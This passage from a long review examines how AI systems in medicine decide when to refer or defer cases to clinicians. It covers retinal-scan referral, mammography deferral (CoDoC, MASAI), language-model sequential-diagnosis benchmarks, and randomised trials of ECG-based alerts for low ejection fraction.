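The 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists can miss a dangerous diagnosis every time and still meet the guarantee. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a blood clot in the lung. The lists could omit the clot for all 50 if they contained the true diagnosis for 900 of the other 950. A hospital can set a separate limit for each diagnosis, but it needs enough past cases of the rare ones. The length of the list also doesn't reflect how harmful a mistake would be, so a choice between two mild infections triggers a referral just as readily as a choice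 between a mild infection and meningitis. It doesn't show whether the specialist could do better, either.

### Referral by urgency at Moorfields

Some systems recommend referral based on the patient's disease, regardless of how certain the model is. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example from Google's DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system used optical coherence tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the retina from reflected light, to suggest urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only.

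De Fauw and colleagues' system for reading eye scans worked in two steps. One neural network turned the scan into a map of 15 categories, including normal tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. A second network, trained on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, used the map to estimate the probability of each disease and suggest an action. The most urgent diagnosis on the scan determined the referral, so a patient with an obvious sight-threatening disease would go to a specialist at once. Under Chow's rule, the system would instead keep that case, because it would be confident of the diagnosis.

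The researchers tested the system on 997 other patients, using their later medical records to determine the correct referral. The system's referral was wrong for 5.5% of them. The two best of eight experts, both retina specialists, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scan, and the system did significantly better than the other six. It never suggested observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

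That accuracy depended on the scanner. When the system was tested on 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine, the error rate was 46.6%. The researchers then marked up 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only the network that draws the map, which reduced the error rate to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. A conformal guarantee based on patients from the first scanner would not have applied to the new scans, because they came from a different population.

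*Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports HERMES, a trial that used the system outside the hospital. Community optometrists sent in their patients' scans, and the system returned a diagnosis, a decision on whether to refer, and a level of urgency. The randomised part of the trial compared remote review by eye specialists with standard referral. The AI was part of a linked accuracy study, so the randomised comparison doesn't show how its suggestions affect care.

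### CoDoC and the choice between reader and machine

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) uses the idea behind learning to defer with a diagnostic model that nobody can retrain. Regulators often approve medical AI in a fixed form, and its makers may keep how it works secret. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) therefore used only the confidence score that the model produces for each image. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

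For each case in a tuning set, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer from a biopsy or laboratory test. It uses these to estimate how often the clinician and the model are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. A weight sets how much a gain in sensitivity counts relative to a gain in specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage.

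When there are few tuning cases, many different score bands can fit them equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid this. It performed almost the same as a plain search for the best cut-offs when the tuning set was large, and better on a US set with only 26 cancers for tuning.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and sometimes a third settles the result. CoDoC accepted the model's answer on most scans and sent the rest to these readers.

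| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per scan. The more sensitive setting would find about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading, and raise about 10 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues counted its specificity as no worse than double reading's because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. In screening, where almost all the women are healthy, that margin would permit nearly 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women. The other setting slightly improved both sensitivity and specificity. Its reduction in false positives is given in the abstract as 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about a fifth.

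CoDoC worked fairly well with readers whose opinions had not been used to tune it. In the English test set, it improved the sensitivity, specificity or both of every such reader, raising sensitivity by an average of 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9 points. After the researchers tuned the deferral rule on local cases, CoDoC also worked in a US population on which the diagnostic model was less accurate.

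All of this work was simulated using opinions that clinicians had already given, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical". Later researchers adapted the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies it to liver scarring and reports that radiologists needed to assess 74% to 92% fewer scans.

### One radiologist or two

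MASAI, a Swedish trial, used a simpler rule in practice. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This cut-off was fixed, and the system did not predict which radiologist would do better on a given scan. About 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

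The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that an earlier analysis found more cancers detected and 44.2% less reading work in the AI group. Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily good, since some would never have harmed the woman. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

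| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The top of that range was still below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the result met their standard for being no worse.

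The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but roughly two-thirds of it would appear even if all the extra cancers found at screening were harmless. The trial counts interval cancers as the missed cancers. If the AI group had had the same interval cancer rate as the control group, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised its sensitivity to about 78%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. A fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence, but the trial's estimate of that fall is imprecise.

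The MASAI trial also cannot isolate the effect of the referral rule. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains, and those marks may have caused some or all of the extra detection. The trial does show that a programme can drop the second reader for most women without a large increase in interval cancers, provided that the remaining reader has this kind of help.

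### Is the specialist better at the hard cases?

Referring uncertain cases makes sense only if the specialist is more accurate than the model on those cases. Her overall accuracy can't establish that. Suppose she is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the model's predictions are uncertain for 200 of them. If the same blurred images are hard for both to read, she might be right on 140 of those 200 while the model's best guess is right on 150. Referring them would then produce 10 fewer correct answers and use up 200 appointments.

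Dvijotham and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using chest X-rays from people attending tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. The task was to decide who needed a laboratory sputum test. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems had read the same X-rays, and all five systems did better overall. CoDoC sent roughly a quarter to a third of cases to a radiologist, and this still raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points, so a human who is worse on average can still help with well-chosen cases.

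For the two best systems, deferral brought no significant improvement. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by tuning it on the test cases and letting it defer in up to ten separate bands of scores, but deferral still brought almost no improvement. No rule based on those systems' confidence scores could have picked out a useful group of cases for the radiologists.

In other settings, the human and the machine have different strengths. In the liver study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring. In the English mammograms, the model had significantly lower specificity than the reader among women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's scans without knowing their ages. This recovered much of the loss, but the combination still did no better than the reader alone.

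If the AI misjudges a case without giving it an uncertain score, the case never reaches the extra reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested MASAI's version of the AI on Norwegian mammograms. The AI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers, so MASAI's rule would have sent the other 55% of interval cancers to a single radiologist. A second reader might still have missed many of these, because some interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier scan. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) allowed for this by having two radiologists sort the earlier scans of 429 women into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where cancer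 had clearly been missed.

Specialists also disagree with one another. The eight experts in the Moorfields study gave the same answer for only 63.5% of patients, even with all the available information. That information did make them more accurate. With the scan alone, six of the eight did significantly worse than the AI, but only three did when they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. A specialist who can examine the patient, ask questions or order another test has an advantage over a second reader of the same image, and the CoDoC simulations did not measure it.

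Those simulations also used opinions from routine work, in which hard cases were mixed with easy ones. A specialist who receives only deferred cases would see one hard case after another and know that the system had deferred them. She might take more care or order more tests. Researchers would have to send deferred cases to specialists in live care to find out, and compare their answers with those the system would have given.

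## How well do language models choose tests and referrals?

The systems described so far choose from a short list, such as a few laboratory tests or two possible readers. A language model can generate any request that can be put into words, from a question about travel to an order for a biopsy. This makes it a candidate for sequential diagnosis, in which each question or test is chosen based on earlier results. Many medical exams for language models don't measure this skill because they present the whole case at once.

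### A hard case as a game

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark at Microsoft by turning 304 consecutive cases into games. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the cases as diagnostic puzzles between 2017 and 2025. The player, a physician or a model, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The player can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the game.

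A second language model acts as gatekeeper. It holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it. A request for "blood work" is too vague, so the player has to name the test. The gatekeeper reports results but doesn't interpret them.

Players often order tests that the published case never mentions. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that such results were not available, so players could tell that they had departed from the real doctors' workup. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without telling the player it was invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 replies, some with real results and some with invented ones, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussing the eight, the panel concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

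A third model grades the player's answer on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the answer would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. Physicians regraded 112 answers and disagreed with the model's grading on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

Each game also ends with a total cost. A round of questions counts as one visit and costs $300. Software prices each test by matching it to a US billing code and looking up that code in a large health system's 2023 price list.

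### Five roles for one model

Nori and colleagues also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system in which a single language model takes five roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little, while Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, weighing the value of further information through discussion rather than calculation.

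One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes and asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a toxic alcohol test supported this, and the total cost was $795.

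| Player | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The five roles mainly lowered o3's costs. With a budget, MAI-DxO solved about four more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, at less than a third of the cost. Without a budget, its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but its saving was. Only the combined panels were significantly more accurate than o3, and they cost almost as much as o3 did. Weaker models gained more from the five roles, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points.

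### The physicians' 20%

The physicians in the table attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models attempted all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap in scores, because MAI-DxO without a budget scored 83.9% on the same 56 cases.

The working conditions also help explain why the physicians solved only 20% of the cases, and why the best of them reached only 41%. The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues asked them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, since the answers are on the journal's website. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. In practice, a family doctor could look things up, ask a colleague and refer the patient, but the game has no option to consult a specialist. The 20% therefore measures how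 often a generalist, working alone and from memory, can solve a case that the journal chose partly for its difficulty.

Every patient in the benchmark has a disease notable enough to publish. None is healthy or has a complaint that will clear up by itself, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false positives. The benchmark wouldn't penalize a player for suspecting a rare tumour in everyone with a headache, but in a family practice that player would order many useless scans.

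MAI-DxO's advantage may shrink or disappear on more ordinary cases. In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it with three other language models on 200 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. It did worse than plain prompting with all three. With DeepSeek-V3, MAI-DxO succeeded in 45.0% of cases at $1,497 each, compared with 56.8% at $737 for a simple prompt. None of the three models was o3, and Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so the rerun may not show MAI-DxO at its best. The results do suggest that its five roles need a strong model, since the worst results came with Llama-3.3, which succeeded in 50.3% of cases with a simple prompt and 30.8% with MAI-DxO.

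The invented results are harder to assess. Nori and colleagues published the transcript of a case about a breathless 63-year-old woman with thickened tissue around her kidneys, heart and large blood vessels. MAI-DxO first ordered a blood test for an immune disorder, and the gatekeeper invented a normal result. MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy to test for Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of immune cells, and stated beforehand which cell markers would confirm it. The gatekeeper invented a biopsy result with exactly those markers.

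The gatekeeper had the diagnosis when it wrote the test results, although no reply in that exchange names it and a reviewer looking for leaks could reasonably pass each one. Real biopsies can miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive, and blood tests can be misleading. If invented results are clearer and more reliable than real ones, ordering an unusual test helps more often in the game than it would in a hospital. Physicians played with the same gatekeeper, so the effect wouldn't necessarily give the models an advantage, but it could inflate everyone's score, especially for players who order many tests.

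### Models that learn to spend less

MAI-DxO keeps testing costs down by following instructions, but a model can also be trained to order fewer and cheaper tests. If it trains on thousands of old cases and is rewarded only for the right diagnosis, it gets the same reward for reaching that diagnosis after two well-chosen tests as after ten, and it doesn't learn which test made the difference.

Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, add a reward for individual choices. During training, the software samples the model's next step several times. If the samples disagree, a sign that the model is uncertain, the software generates short continuations from each of the leading options. It gives each continuation credit for a correct diagnosis and subtracts penalties for the number of tests, their price and any request for a test that isn't in the record.

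Suppose the model is choosing among an ultrasound, a CT scan and an immediate diagnosis. After the ultrasound, three of four continuations end correctly, and a penalty of 0.05 brings the average score to 0.70. The CT scan also leads to three correct endings, but its penalty is 0.20, so it scores 0.55. An immediate diagnosis is correct in one of four continuations and scores 0.25. The reward is the chosen option's score minus the average of all three, which is 0.50. The model therefore gets a reward of 0.20 for choosing the ultrasound and −0.25 for diagnosing immediately.

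Peng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in this way on 23,377 cases from MIMIC-IV. They compared it with larger models on new MIMIC-IV cases, the 1,500 cases in the public ClinicalBench set, and 952 cases from a partner hospital.

| Cases | GPT-5.4: correct, test cost | CDPR: correct, test cost |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 42.9%, $62.80 | 53.1%, $36.65 |
| ClinicalBench | 56.0%, $18.46 | 59.1%, $17.33 |
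| Partner hospital | 37.0%, $67.39 | 30.1%, $16.58 |

The small model's lead over GPT-5.4 was largest on records from the database it was trained on. At the partner hospital, the examinations it ordered cost a quarter as much as GPT-5.4's, but its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower. Peng and colleagues suggest that many of the hospital's cases are complex and need several kinds of examination. A model that has learned to order few examinations for one hospital's patients may order too few for another's.

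In MIMIC-IV, though, the lower spending doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. When Peng and colleagues retrained CDPR without the penalty for price, the average bill rose from $36.65 to $79.20 and accuracy fell by a point. Three physicians who didn't know which system had made each choice also rated 300 of CDPR's intermediate decisions. They gave CDPR an average of 4.7 out of 5 for how much a step would advance the diagnosis, compared with 4.0 for the next best system. CDPR was still wrong about nearly half the MIMIC-IV patients.

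GraphDx, which Tan and colleagues compared with MAI-DxO, adds a map of diseases, findings and tests to an unmodified language model. To build the map, DeepSeek-V3 records which findings are hallmarks, common, rare or practically impossible for each disease on a list. It also records which tests can confirm each finding and how expensive and invasive they are. During a case, ordinary software adds up the evidence for each disease and looks for findings that would separate the leading candidates. It then ranks tests by the findings they could settle, divided by a figure that rises with price and invasiveness. Tan and colleagues chose this ratio because a full value-of-information calculation would be too slow for a live conversation.

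GraphDx with DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 83.0% of the MIMIC-IV cases, at $341 a case. The list of diseases helps a lot when it includes the patient's disease. When Tan and colleagues deliberately left the disease off the list, the average score was 7.65 out of 10, compared with 6.66 for plain prompting, and the saving fell to about 23%. The dollar figures are also rough, because a language model estimated the prices, and its average error was $226 on the 143 estimates that experts checked.

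### When to stop testing

A system that chooses tests must also decide when it has enough information to stop. Wu and Rus (2026) studied this decision separately in *Safe to Stop?*, using records of 1,834 emergency department visits for abdominal pain, each with one of nine diagnoses. At every step, a language model proposed a diagnosis and a next test, and a second program chose whether to accept the diagnosis, run the test or defer to a human.

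The second program estimates how likely the current diagnosis is to be wrong. If the risk is below a threshold, it accepts the diagnosis and stops. If the risk is still too high after a set number of tests, it defers. Wu and Rus wanted no more than 25% of the accepted diagnoses to be wrong. A program could meet that limit by deferring almost everyone, so they also required it to accept a diagnosis for at least 70% of patients.

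Each stopping rule was fixed in advance and then tested on 367 new patients. One rule accepted a diagnosis for 280 of them, and 51 of those diagnoses were wrong. If the rule's true error rate were 25%, the maximum allowed, about 70 errors would be expected, and 51 or fewer would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. Similarly, a rule that accepted a diagnosis for exactly 70% of patients, the minimum allowed, would do so for about 257 of the 367, and 280 or more would be about as unlikely. Passing both checks bounds the chance that a rule breaks either limit. The bound holds even if the risk estimates are inaccurate, though poor estimates make the checks harder to pass.

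In another 367 patients, the rule accepted 78.8% of diagnoses, of which 16.9% were wrong, after an average of 0.68 tests. When the language model decided when to stop, it diagnosed every patient, was wrong 30.8% of the time and ordered an average of 1.53 tests. Much of that difference arose because the rule could defer a diagnosis and the model could not. When the model could also defer, the rule's error rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than the model's.

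Wu and Rus measured how well different scores separated wrong diagnoses from right ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's own judgement of when to stop did barely better than that, at 0.552. The probability it gave its leading diagnosis reached 0.715, and the trained risk estimate reached 0.853.

The bound holds only if the developers haven't seen the answers for the patients they use in the check. Wu and Rus had seen theirs during earlier work, and they call the results exploratory, not a safety certificate. When they redrew the development data 20 times, this kind of rule, which picks at random among a few simpler ones, passed six times, while a single fixed rule passed 15 times. The limit also applies to the average across patients, so a rule can meet it while doing badly on one of the nine diagnoses.

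Wu and Rus also found that more tests didn't make the model more accurate. It was wrong for 28.3% of patients when it had only the history and first measurements, and for 34.3% after the full work-up. An extra test result can't make decisions worse on average if the evidence is weighed correctly. Evidently, either these models weigh it incorrectly or the many blank results in the records cause errors.

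Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMedAgent*, report the same effect with a model that reads images as well as text. In 175 test cases, the model was right when it saw selected evidence and wrong when it saw all of it. For one patient with eye disease, it reached the correct answer from measurements and biomarkers costing $120, but ranked that answer lower after also seeing the scans, which brought the total to $570. Extra evidence will also have corrected some diagnoses, so the 175 cases don't show the net effect, but Ma and colleagues say that selecting evidence was more accurate overall on all three of their benchmarks. In CDPR's tests, a model that read the whole record got 50.2% right, slightly less than the model of the same size that picked its own tests. Stopping early can therefore keep such a model from making mistakes, but that isn't a reason for a physician to order fewer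 tests.

### Treat or refer

A family doctor's most important next step may be to refer the patient. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for that decision, built from 2,428 real visits to a primary care network. Two senior physicians checked each case, including whether the referral had been necessary. A model has up to ten turns to question a simulated patient, examine her or order tests, and must then either diagnose and treat her or refer her.

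The benchmark counts missed referrals, in which the model treats a patient who needed a specialist, separately from needless referrals, in which it refers a patient the practice could have treated. The test set has 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who didn't.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Needless referrals | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% | $253 |
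| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% | $231 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% | $147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% | $218 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% | $34 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 16 models at diagnosis, but it missed about 135 of the 201 referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed far fewer but referred most of the patients whom a family doctor could have treated.

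The first four models in the table were only slightly better than chance at telling which patients needed a specialist. If a model referred patients at random, the share of necessary referrals it missed and the share of other patients it referred needlessly would add up to 100%. For example, if it referred 40% of patients, it would miss 60% of the necessary referrals and needlessly refer 40% of the others. For these four models, the two shares add up to between 89% and 95%. A model that treated everyone would make the right choice for 58.6% of the patients, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, at 60.2%.

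Local custom may partly explain these results, since the correct answers reflect which cases doctors in one network refer. But a model that followed stricter or looser customs would tend to refer either too rarely or too often, and most of these models made many mistakes of both kinds. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no longer their makers' newest models, and their successors may do better. But this evidence suggests that a higher diagnosis score would be a poor reason to expect that improvement.

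A model can identify the right disease and still choose the wrong next step. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a patient reported blood in his stool, and an examination found an irregular mass in his rectum. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, ordered more tests and correctly suspected cancer, but then began treating it in the family practice instead of referring him. After training with a penalty for choosing wrongly between treatment and referral, a version of the same model referred the patient immediately. Overall, the training helped only a little, reducing missed referrals from 89.6% to 82.1% while raising unnecessary ones from 21.1% to 26.1%.

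*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Experts rated possible actions for each patient by their likely benefit or harm, so the benchmark counts omissions, such as a missed referral or necessary test, as well as harmful recommendations, such as a dangerous drug. Across 31 language models, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases, and omissions made up about 77% of the errors.

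### Requests that always go through

Simulated cases let researchers give the same patient to 16 models and 21 physicians, which no hospital could do. Researchers can count every test ordered and compare the costs. They can also record missed referrals without harm to anyone, which is hardly possible with real patients.

The patients in these simulations are very cooperative, however. Chen and colleagues made some of theirs impatient, distrustful or confused, and two physicians judged 94% of the patients' replies to be realistic, but none of them refuses a biopsy. In Microsoft's benchmark, the woman with thickened tissue around her kidneys has a needle biopsy of it as soon as MAI-DxO asks, and the result is ready for the next turn. She can't bleed, get worse while waiting for the result or decide to go home. Nori and colleagues use price as a rough stand-in for such burdens, and name risk,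 discomfort and waiting among the things a practical system would have to consider.

Tests missing from the record are a problem here too, as they were for SepsisLab. When a model requests one, Microsoft's gatekeeper makes up a result. Chen and colleagues' benchmark returns that the result is unavailable, but it also gives the model a list of the tests in the record. The list reveals which tests the real doctors ordered, so the benchmark only measures how well the model chooses among them. CDPR's penalty for requesting unrecorded tests similarly trains the model to stay close to the doctors' habits, even where a test they never ordered would have been better.

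In these studies, a model that requests a scan also gets the result without a clinician having to order it. A decision-support tool can only prompt a physician, who may have already ordered the scan, have a good reason not to, or be too busy to read the message. A model that chooses tests well in a simulation could therefore have very little effect in a clinic.

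## Do these prompts change care in randomised trials?

Researchers can test whether prompts change care by running the software on every patient's data, showing the results to only some clinicians, and comparing the two groups. They need a comparison group because clinicians would have ordered some of the same tests without prompts, so counting how often they follow prompts can't show whether care changed. Two large trials have made this comparison for ECG algorithms that look for a low ejection fraction, one in American primary care and the other in a Taiwanese hospital.

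### EAGLE's emails

Barry and colleagues asked clinicians about emails suggesting an echocardiogram. Those emails came from the American trial, EAGLE, which Mayo Clinic ran in Minnesota and Wisconsin. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes four months of work on the report behind the emails. Designers interviewed clinicians and watched them work, and five clinicians then tried a prototype on real patient data.

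*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the AI results or continue usual care. The trial included 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure who had an ECG as part of their routine care. Within 90 days, clinicians with the AI results had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% in the other group. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports this difference as five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

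The algorithm flagged about 6% of patients. In the control group, it flagged them without sending an email, so the trial also shows what happens to such patients when clinicians aren't prompted.

| Flagged patients in EAGLE | Clinician got the prompt | Clinician got no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 19.5% | 14.5% |

Of every 100 patients whose clinicians received one of these prompts, about 50 had a scan within 90 days, but 38 would have had one anyway. Roughly one prompt in nine therefore led to an additional scan, and one in 20 to an additional diagnosis. The other 50 patients had no scan in that time, even though their clinicians received reminders.

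Assuming every diagnosis was made by echocardiogram, 39% of scans in the prompted group found a low ejection fraction, against 38% in the control group, where clinicians chose whom to scan without prompts. If the emails had led clinicians to scan patients less likely to have the condition, the share in the prompted group would have been lower.

The flagged patients don't account for the whole effect, which was five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Of those 1,000, 60 have a positive result, and a gain of 5 percentage points among them makes three extra diagnoses. The other two would have to come from patients with a negative result, whose clinicians received no email about them. Rounding and chance could explain a difference that small. Taking part in the trial may also have made some clinicians think of heart failure more often.

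### An alert that leaves the next step open

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a separately developed algorithm at a teaching hospital in Taipei. The trial included 13,631 inpatients under the care of non-cardiologists who had an ECG between November 2022 and May 2023. When the algorithm rated a patient in the intervention group as high-risk, an alert appeared on the doctor's screen. The alert showed the risk without recommending what to do about it, whereas the prompt in EAGLE suggested a particular test.

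The researchers allocated patients by their hospital record numbers, so one doctor could have patients in both groups. If the alerts made a doctor more watchful in general, her control patients would have benefited too, and the trial would understate the effect.

Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% in the control group. After adjusting for timing and differences between doctors, Tsai and colleagues estimated that the rate of diagnosis was 50% higher with the alert (95% confidence interval 11% to 103%). Almost the same proportion of patients had an echocardiogram in each group, 17.1% in the alert group and 17.3% in the control group.

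The published counts for flagged patients show where the extra diagnoses came from.

| Flagged patients in Taiwan | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 629 | 583 |
| Cardiology consultation | 184 (29.3%) | 137 (23.5%) |
| Echocardiogram | 231 (36.7%) | 248 (42.5%) |
| Neither of these | 310 (49.3%) | 266 (45.6%) |
| Low ejection fraction found | 79 (12.6%) | 50 (8.6%) |

Doctors who saw the alert ordered an echocardiogram for only 231 of 629 flagged patients. This was a slightly smaller share than among doctors who saw no alert, though the difference was not significant in the trial's analysis. Yet 79 of those 231 scans (34%) showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 20% in the control group.

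The alert group had more diagnoses from fewer scans, which is odd. Tsai and colleagues suggest that doctors responded to the alert by examining patients more carefully or calling a cardiologist, then scanned those who looked most likely to have a weak heart. The counts partly support this, since patients who had both a consultation and a scan account for about 70% of the gain in diagnoses among flagged patients. But among patients scanned without a cardiologist's involvement, the scan also found a low ejection fraction more often with the alert (32%) than without it (18%). Either the ward doctors were better at choosing whom to scan on their own, or the alert group happened to include more flagged patients with weak hearts.

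Tsai and colleagues looked at consultations only after noticing that scans hadn't increased. Researchers who devise an analysis to explain a surprising result are likely to find something, and Tsai and colleagues describe theirs as a source of hypotheses for later trials.

The Taiwan data show no sign that doctors took the absence of an alert as reassurance. Doctors in the alert group scanned 14.5% of unflagged patients, compared with 14.4% in the control group. They found 25 cases of low ejection fraction in the alert group and 21 in the control group, among about 6,200 patients in each. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from a third fewer diagnoses in the alert group to more than twice as many, so the nearly identical scanning rates are better evidence than the diagnosis counts.

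About the same share of patients died within 30 days, 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without. This is weak evidence about the value of an earlier diagnosis, because the alert group had only 33 more diagnoses among nearly 7,000 patients. Even a very effective treatment could hardly have changed the 30-day death rate.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers changed the trial's main outcome. They had registered a multi-centre trial of 84,000 patients that would count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days. Instead, they ran it at one hospital, raised the limit to 50% and shortened the follow-up to 30 days. They updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients had their ECGs. They give reasons for each change, including that the higher limit was more relevant to inpatients. But the choice of limit matters because the alert mainly uncovered moderate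 cases. The published counts for an ejection fraction of 30% or less add up to 18 patients in each group, but they don't show the result at the original limit of 35%.

### Was it the wording?

Among flagged patients, the share who had a scan rose by 11.5 percentage points in EAGLE, where the message suggested a scan, and fell by about 6 points in Taiwan, where it didn't. The wording may explain the difference, but the trials also differed in other ways. EAGLE's clinicians received reminders when they did nothing, and an outpatient with no symptoms may go years without a heart scan unless somebody thinks to order one. The Taiwanese patients were already in hospital, with cardiologists nearby, and were more likely to have a scan even without an alert. Bollmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, with the alert leading to more imaging where doctors tend to miss the condition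 and to better-targeted consultation where they already watch patients closely. To separate the effects of wording and setting, researchers would need to give doctors in the same setting different versions of the message.

In both trials, about half of the flagged patients got no follow-up that the researchers measured. Some of the decisions not to follow up were surely right. Several clinicians Barry and colleagues interviewed had patients whose cancer treatment or other problems came first. Neither trial recorded enough data to show how many unscanned patients had a weak heart.

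### The pooled estimate

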